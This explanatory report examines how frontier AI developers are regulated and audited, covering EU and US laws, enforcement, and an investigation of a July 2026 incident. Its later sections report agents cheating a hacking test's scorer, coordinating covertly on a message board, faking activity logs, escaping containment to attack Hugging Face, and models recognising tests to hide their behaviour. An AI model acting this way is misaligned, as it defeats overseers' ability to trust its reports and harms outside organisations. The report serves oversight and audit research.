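Regulators and researchers have suggested many safeguards. An agency can move supervisors to a different firm every five years or so, and make them wait several years before they join one they supervised. It can bring in outsiders to review their work, or assign someone on the team to argue against the team's conclusions. Two agencies with overlapping duties are harder to capture than one. An agency can also ask several firms the same question at once, so that an evasive answer stands out.

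Most of these safeguards have drawbacks. Rotating inspectors loses the knowledge of a particular firm that makes permanent supervision worthwhile, and a long wait before taking an industry job may deter the engineers an AI regulator most needs. Comparing several firms has fewer drawbacks and also reveals dangers that they share. Few of these safeguards have been rigorously tested, so judgments about which work best rest largely on experience and common sense.

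Capture would be a particular concern if the AI industry helped to run its own regulator. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers. FINRA's members fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could offer higher salaries than a government department. But FINRA oversees thousands of brokers, while a body that depended on fees from five or six AI companies would have a strong reason not to offend any of them.

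### Supervising AI developers like banks

Wills proposes a law that would require companies to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would receive regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

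There are several reasons to assign a dedicated team of supervisors to each frontier AI developer. A company can't easily prepare for an official who may ask for anything, whereas it can prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did. Supervisors could also learn about a new model's abilities during the months when only the developer's own staff use it, which inspections timed around the release would miss. A team for each firm is expensive, but few companies train the most capable models, so the government would need only a few teams.

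Bank supervisors mostly examine whether a bank manages its risks well, and look at the raw data when something seems wrong. An AI supervisor could likewise review how a company plans and records its safety tests, and repeat a test if its result looked odd, rather than check everything itself. Some developers already let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside the company for a period, but a supervisor would have a legal right to stay.

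Wills also sees a risk that the supervisor would keep gaining duties until it neglected the gravest dangers, so he recommends limiting its job to the most capable systems and the most serious risks. He thinks governments can attract some talented people by letting them make real decisions in the public interest. That may be enough to recruit a team of 20, but it is less likely to keep them once they have learnt things that a developer would pay for.

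A harder objection is that AI has no agreed measures of risk. Bank supervisors have value at risk, despite its faults. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged, and the American commission aims for less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the chance that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon. Without one, supervisors could not check a model against a limit, and two of them might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

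Supporters answer that the difficulty of measuring a danger is a reason to prefer supervision. A legislature can't write a good fixed rule about a danger nobody knows how to measure, but officials who watch a developer closely can learn as they go. This is a good argument about gathering information, but it is weaker when the supervisor has to order a company to stop. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had accepted ways to measure risk, decades of practice and clear legal powers, and they still spent months gathering evidence. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake in a release could dispute what every test result meant.

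A supervisor could avoid some of these disputes by setting certain triggers in advance. A developer might have to delay a release if it had skipped a promised test, if officials couldn't reproduce an important result, or if a warning had gone unresolved for more than 60 days. A supervisor could check these from the company's records and a rerun of the test, without having to measure how dangerous the model is.

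## What can regulators of frontier AI now require, inspect and punish?

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models, fine it and order a dangerous model off the market. California's AI law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report some incidents, but gives officials no inspection powers. Neither the European Union nor any American state stations supervisors inside AI developers. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so federal officials depend on general powers and on companies' promises.

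The table summarizes the main laws as of December 2026. The last row covers California's ordinary business and nuisance law, which the state has used against OpenAI.

| Law | Standard | Power to inspect | Heaviest sanctions | Enforcer | Start and first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document every general-purpose model; test the riskiest ones and reduce their risks | Demand information; test a model, with access to its source code | Fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Powers began on 2 August 2026; first information requests later that month |
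| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | None | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | A new state office assesses developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's general law | No unfair or fraudulent business practices; no public nuisance | Subpoenas | Court orders; loss of profits; $2,500 per violation | Attorney general | Suit against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 |

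### The European code

The AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must document how its model works, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the data it trained on. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, report serious incidents, keep it secure and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says the dangers include misuse for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

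These duties are process standards, and the Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it agree, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not.

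Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites guidelines in which the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information. This resembles Harrington's two groups of factories, except that a developer joins the better-treated group by signing a document, whereas a factory had to pass an inspection.

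### From a letter to a recall

If the AI Office suspects that a developer has weakened a safety test and recorded a pass, it can request documents and information under the power described in the European Commission's *Article 91*. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it can ask for the paperwork the Act already requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal demand.

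If the answers aren't enough, or if the Commission's panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The office can appoint outside experts for this and ask for access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. Officials could therefore rerun the weak test, or replace it with a better one, instead of relying on the developer's result.

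Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to the way companies settle European competition cases without a finding against them.

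Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model. But Mondaq, a legal news site, reports the full 3% for these offences too and traces the lower figures to Article 99, which concerns other AI systems. The wording of Article 101 supports Mondaq. If the fine for withholding evidence were lower than the fine for the breach itself, a company that had broken the rules would have a reason to withhold evidence.

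The steps escalate in much the same order as the enforcement pyramid, but they leave two gaps. According to Mondaq, the office's power to visit premises and interview staff applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model. For the models themselves, Articles 91 to 93 rely on documents and remote access. An official who never meets the people who ran a test will find it harder to get the kind of tip that Braithwaite's inspectors got from head nurses. The second gap is that withdrawal and recall are designed for models on the European market, so they can do little about a model that only the developer's own staff are using.

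### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

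One set of requests was about safety, covering how companies secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

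The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq says the requests to model providers are binding and that ignoring them can lead to a fine.

The safety questions followed several incidents in which AI models hacked outside companies during tests. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The Commission also said it was building its own secure environments for testing models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Without such environments, its power to evaluate a model would depend heavily on the developer's equipment.

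The closest precedent for how quickly the Commission might escalate is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's application to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The Commission does eventually impose large fines on technology companies, such as the €890 million it fined Google in July 2026 under another digital law. But a frontier AI developer could train and replace several models before a case ended.

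Companies and employees can also report problems to the office, which has opened a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a legal right to complain about the provider. They see how the model behaves with their own customers, so they can give the office information that doesn't come from the developer.

### California's reports and promises

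California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report before it releases a new model. According to Wilson Sonsini's guide to the law, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), it must also send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. These assessments cover catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally, including unreleased ones. The developer does the assessments itself, and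 it can choose a different "reasonable schedule" for sending the summaries if it tells the office in writing.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or faster if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests. The version of the statute published by CounselStack requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model and to explain why it qualifies, so the developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported.

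The ban on materially false or misleading statements may be the most useful provision for an enforcer. A large developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its own framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. A company that promised a strong test in its framework, ran a weak one and announced that it had kept its promise would break the law both by running the weak test and by misreporting it. The state would have to prove only that the company had not done what it said, not that the model was dangerous.

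The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, the weakened test saved the developer $20 million a year. Even if the developer were certain to be caught and to pay the full penalty for both violations, it would keep $18 million of that.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the research organisation Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's basic design. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Laws written too early could lock in bad rules, and this one is supposed to produce the evidence for better ones. The report also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

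Both improvements concern the "verify" half, which is limited. The law doesn't require audits or give regulators the power to test a model or demand the records behind a summary. Checking a developer's claims therefore depends largely on employees coming forward, and the law protects those who report catastrophic risks or violations.

### An escape that didn't count

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. (A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves.)

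| Kind of incident | The July breach |
|---|---|
| Someone reaches, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No sign of harm on the scale required |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

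The second kind has a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It can arise when a model evades its developer's control, according to CounselStack's copy of the definition, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both, but did not cause harm on that scale.

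It is unclear whether the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that it expressly does. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident and covers only tests designed to bring out the deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack targets in a closed environment. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

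The institute was less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, because the public reports it used did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. It is hardest to prove that the breach showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the breach revealed abilities the company already knew about, and a critic could reply that it revealed an inability to contain those abilities. The official view that the breach fell outside the law is therefore reasonable, but other readings are possible.

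Legislators had considered a wider definition of a critical incident, but amendments limited some kinds to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

A flood of trivial reports would waste the office's time. But aviation regulators would learn very little if airlines reported only crashes, and an AI regulator likewise needs to hear about early breaches, such as an escape that injures nobody, if it hopes to act before a disaster.

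Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Nobody can test Wiener's claim, and he was running for Congress when he made it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

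On 22 August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, which closely matches the July breach. OpenAI also wanted stronger security against models that try to evade a developer's internal controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that SB 53 already makes developers assess the risk of a model escaping oversight during internal use. The amendment would make explicit that they must also monitor for it.

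### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows California's law in many respects but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She also announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess developers and publish a yearly report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it should have more experience questioning companies than an emergency office does. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

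Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028. An auditor who can read a developer's test records might catch a weak test that California's emergency office would never see. The Gujarat experiment suggests that whether auditors do so will depend on who picks and pays them.

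According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, California also created the first state framework for independent AI auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills (presumably SB 813 and AB 1405). Such a framework could help keep out auditors who are incompetent or not independent, but SB 53 still doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

AI Central, a commentary site, objects that most of the new laws and proposals miss the cause of the July breach. They require tests, audits and reports, but the breach happened because OpenAI had switched off safety systems inside a test environment with an exploitable flaw. The site also argues that large companies can afford the legal and compliance staff such rules demand and smaller competitors can't. SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses that concern. The objection about the cause of the breach is stronger, although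 a good auditor would presumably examine the test environment too.

### Federal promises and bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

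The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate companies. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that a commission official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry does not establish a violation, and the commission can request information without ever bringing a case.

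Several pending bills would go further. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single year-long violation could cost about $91 million, compared with $1 million in California. A daily penalty also gives a company a reason to stop quickly if someone has found the violation.

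Besides having outside organisations review developers, the FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and make them disclose their owners. It would also have GAO report annually on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts four kinds of reportable incident in the bill, three of which require no harm. One of those three is losing control of a model, so the July breach would almost certainly have been reportable.

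The draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026) deals with the test problem differently. It covers models that try to gain unauthorised access to systems or evade human oversight. It exempts behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to elicit it, the model was not in public use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in public use. A developer would not have to report every success in a hacking test, but it would have to report an unplanned escape.

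### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Neither of the state's two claims rests on a law written for AI.

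California is suing OpenAI on two grounds. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society.

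OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and has called the attack a "warning shot". The state also alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and put rapid growth ahead of safety. It further alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and reached non-public data on Australian government websites. No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK reported the case.

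Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, the figure comes from OpenAI, which reported more than 80 occasions when agents got out of its control during tests. Most of them may have been far less serious than a cyberattack. The figure emerged after the attorney general opened an investigation under his general powers, not through the state's AI law.

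The attorney general's office also served a subpoena on OpenAI and says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its continuing cooperation with the attorney general. He also complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

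That objection is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems. But it is a weak legal defence, because a widespread practice can still be legally unfair or a nuisance. Regulators with few resources also often start with the most conspicuous case. OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring firms without action against them, and other AI developers will presumably read this complaint closely.

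The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits gained through the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 in total. The sum could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately, but the orders and the forfeited profits probably matter more to the company.

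General law has the advantage that terms such as "unfair" and "nuisance" can cover conduct legislators did not foresee when they listed reportable incidents. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA reviewers found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no broken rule. California was in a similar position after the July breach, and it turned to laws broad enough to let it sue.

That breadth creates uncertainty. No statute specified how secure OpenAI's test environment had to be, so a judge with no special knowledge of AI may now have to set a standard after hearing rival experts. OpenAI can also appeal, which could take years. Businesses can fairly object to learning the rules from a lawsuit, though the objection is weaker when a company has broken public promises about safety.

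The most unusual remedy California seeks is a court order that, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The order would give California a binding safety standard for one developer, which SB 53 does not provide. The court would then need someone with enough access and expertise to tell it whether the monitoring worked.

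## How much can outsiders find out about a frontier AI system?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a frontier AI system when the developer opens its records, but the developer usually decides which records they see and which questions they may answer. The best example so far is the investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of what its agents had done.

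### Six days at OpenAI

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. According to Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits that investigated, OpenAI meant to keep the agents completely isolated from one another. But one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in an internal storage system that other agents could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

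Greenblatt and his fellow investigators found that the agents had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail agents that had cheated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

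The investigators came from Redwood and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises. METR (2026) reports that the company invited them back for two more two-day visits after they asked how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke to some staff. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing power for their analysis.

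The investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The company also confined them to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another. They also could not run the internal prototype that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

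Three people could not read so much material by hand. The message board alone would have required each of them to read about 390 messages and files an hour for six ten-hour days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the resulting analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

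In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The first AI analysis METR received didn't make clear that this was malicious, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had.

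In September, a different group of researchers found earlier activity without any access to OpenAI. They used their own language model to guess where agents might meet online, and it led them to a nearly abandoned wiki. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, agents had been trying to edit the wiki since 11 May, many under names that mentioned OpenAI. By mid-June they were exchanging hints and answers for timed tests. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, around the time visitors arrived from OpenAI's internet addresses.

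OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues from the timing that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face, and criticizes the company for leaving the episode out of the investigation. The evidence about what OpenAI knew is circumstantial, but people searching the public internet found a warning sign that the researchers on site were not permitted to look for.

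### What each kind of evidence shows

An inspector can examine what a model does, how it works internally, how the company made it and how people use it. With each kind of evidence, the inspector can answer only some questions about the system.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (answers and actions) | What the model can do, and how often it misbehaves in a test | Abilities that the test didn't draw out |
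| Written reasoning | The plan behind an action | Plans that the model doesn't write down |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) | Signs of deception that don't appear in the text | The meaning of most of the numbers |
| Training data and code | What behaviour the training rewarded | What the model learned from it |
| Logs of internal use | What the model did on real work | Anything that nobody recorded or somebody altered |
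| Staff | Where to look, and what worries the people who built the model | Dangers that nobody has noticed |
| Documents | What managers knew and promised | Whether anyone kept the promise |

The July investigators had logs and written reasoning, so they could reconstruct what the agents did almost hour by hour, but they could say much less about why. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. This requires training data and the ability to rerun the model under different conditions, such as on tasks it can solve honestly. METR estimated that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Impossible tasks may therefore have contributed to the cheating, but nobody outside OpenAI could test this on the main model.

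Agents can also tamper with logs. Greenblatt reports that agents had faked the results of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes were obvious trials, such as a command that returned at once when it should have paused. Agents also edited some action logs, though the investigators saw no successful change to the records behind the transcripts. An agent that faked results more carefully would have been harder to catch, so an inspector needs logs that the system under inspection can't write to.

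Internal access has helped in at least one direct comparison. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist opening their models to outsiders because they could lose trade secrets or expose private data. Even someone who can only ask a model questions may be able to extract training data or build a low-cost imitation. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked whether an auditor with less access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power.

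They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to perform one audit task each. They varied the number of queries a probe could learn from, its size and how much of the model's inner workings it could access. A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers, so they could reveal the answer alone, then a score for the model's confidence, then the hidden layers one at a time.

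The first task was to measure unfairness, meaning the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor who collects enough of the model's answers can calculate the gap from them.

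In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question. The researchers trained another 1,500 small models and scored each probe by how often it rated a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had, because the developer chose false answers that looked plausible. Adding the confidence score and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69.

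The third task was to detect lies by four real language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers used conversations in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. The table gives average scores on the same scale. (The 0.73 follows from the reported improvement of 0.17.)

| What the auditor could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
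| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor who could see one hidden layer detected lies slightly better with 100 conversations than an auditor who could not see it did with 3,000. Each further layer raised the detection score by 0.01 or less. If this held for frontier models, a developer could give auditors most of what they need to detect lies by letting them see one layer, without handing over the whole model. More computing power made little difference. With 3,000 conversations to learn from, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

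But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where pressure from a harmful request led models to choose a different answer from the one they would normally give, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Training on more data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself.

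This is a serious problem for a safety audit, because auditors most want to catch deception that nobody asked for and that they have no examples of. The models in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five inputs each, so we can infer little about a frontier system from the exact trade-offs between queries and internal access. Other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Still, the results show that access matters much more for some questions than for others. A regulator might accept more queries instead of internal access when it wants to know how often something happens, but not when it suspects that somebody has tampered with the answers.

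Computing power may also matter more in a real investigation than it did in these simulations. METR estimated that its analysis of the July records used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's list prices. An outside team that had to pay for this itself might have been unable to read most of the transcripts it was given.

### Models that never reach the market

Many proposals would have outsiders test a model before its public release. The prototype behind most of the July attack would not have triggered such a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

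A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Staff may use it for months before release, while the developer is still building its safeguards. It may also work close to valuable computers, code and passwords. During the wider incident, OpenAI's agents got into a cluster of the company's computers and obtained secret keys. A customer's chatbot would not normally have been close to anything like that.

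Regulators can see very little of this period. In July, the agents went from a first message to a general method of cheating in a few hours, and they attacked another company within days. Officials could learn from California's quarterly summaries that a company had considered such a danger, but the summaries would arrive far too late to help them stop an attack.

Outsiders have made one broader attempt to examine internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they had internally at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents might work against them. According to The Decoder, the report documents dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR found that redactions had generally not hidden anything important to its conclusions.

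So companies can show outsiders unreleased models when they choose to. But the review only covered 16 February to 16 March, and all four companies took part voluntarily. A developer can be running a more capable model soon after the assessors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a fresh review after any serious incident or major change, and automatic monitoring in between. They also want each audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions and to expire when any of those assumptions stops being true.

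### Models that recognise a test

A test before release also works less well if the model can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often differ from real work. For example, the task may be unusually neat, or the people in it may have invented names.

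Suppose an agent breaks its restrictions in 10% of real jobs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and obeys the restrictions in those. In 1,000 tests, auditors would see about 10 violations instead of 100 and estimate the rate at 1%. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1%.

Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can recognise a test and hide how it would really behave. This account is second-hand, and a model that recognises some tests doesn't necessarily hide something in all of them. The July transcripts are firmer evidence of a related problem. The agents in them knew they were taking a test, read a published paper about it, and went to great lengths to influence what the scorer would see. Greenblatt found that they only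 rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but the difference may not matter much to someone who relies on the score.

Auditors can respond by making their tests look more like ordinary work, but a more capable model may need fewer clues to recognise a test. They can also study records of real work, where the model has less reason to behave unusually well, though a rare and dangerous action may not have happened yet. Finally, they can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. The lie-detection results suggest that this might work for kinds of behaviour that auditors have already seen but might fail for new ones.

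A model's written reasoning has been the easiest evidence for outsiders to examine. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, explains that many models now work through a problem in text before they answer, which gives outsiders clues about why they act as they do. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired had warned colleagues that new model designs might make systems more capable but harder to understand. If developers adopt such designs, auditors could lose the kind of evidence that the July investigation relied on most.

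### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, for example if one relies on the company's own description of its tests and the other on tests the auditors designed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the risks of the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety. At level 3 they take even less on trust. At level 4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

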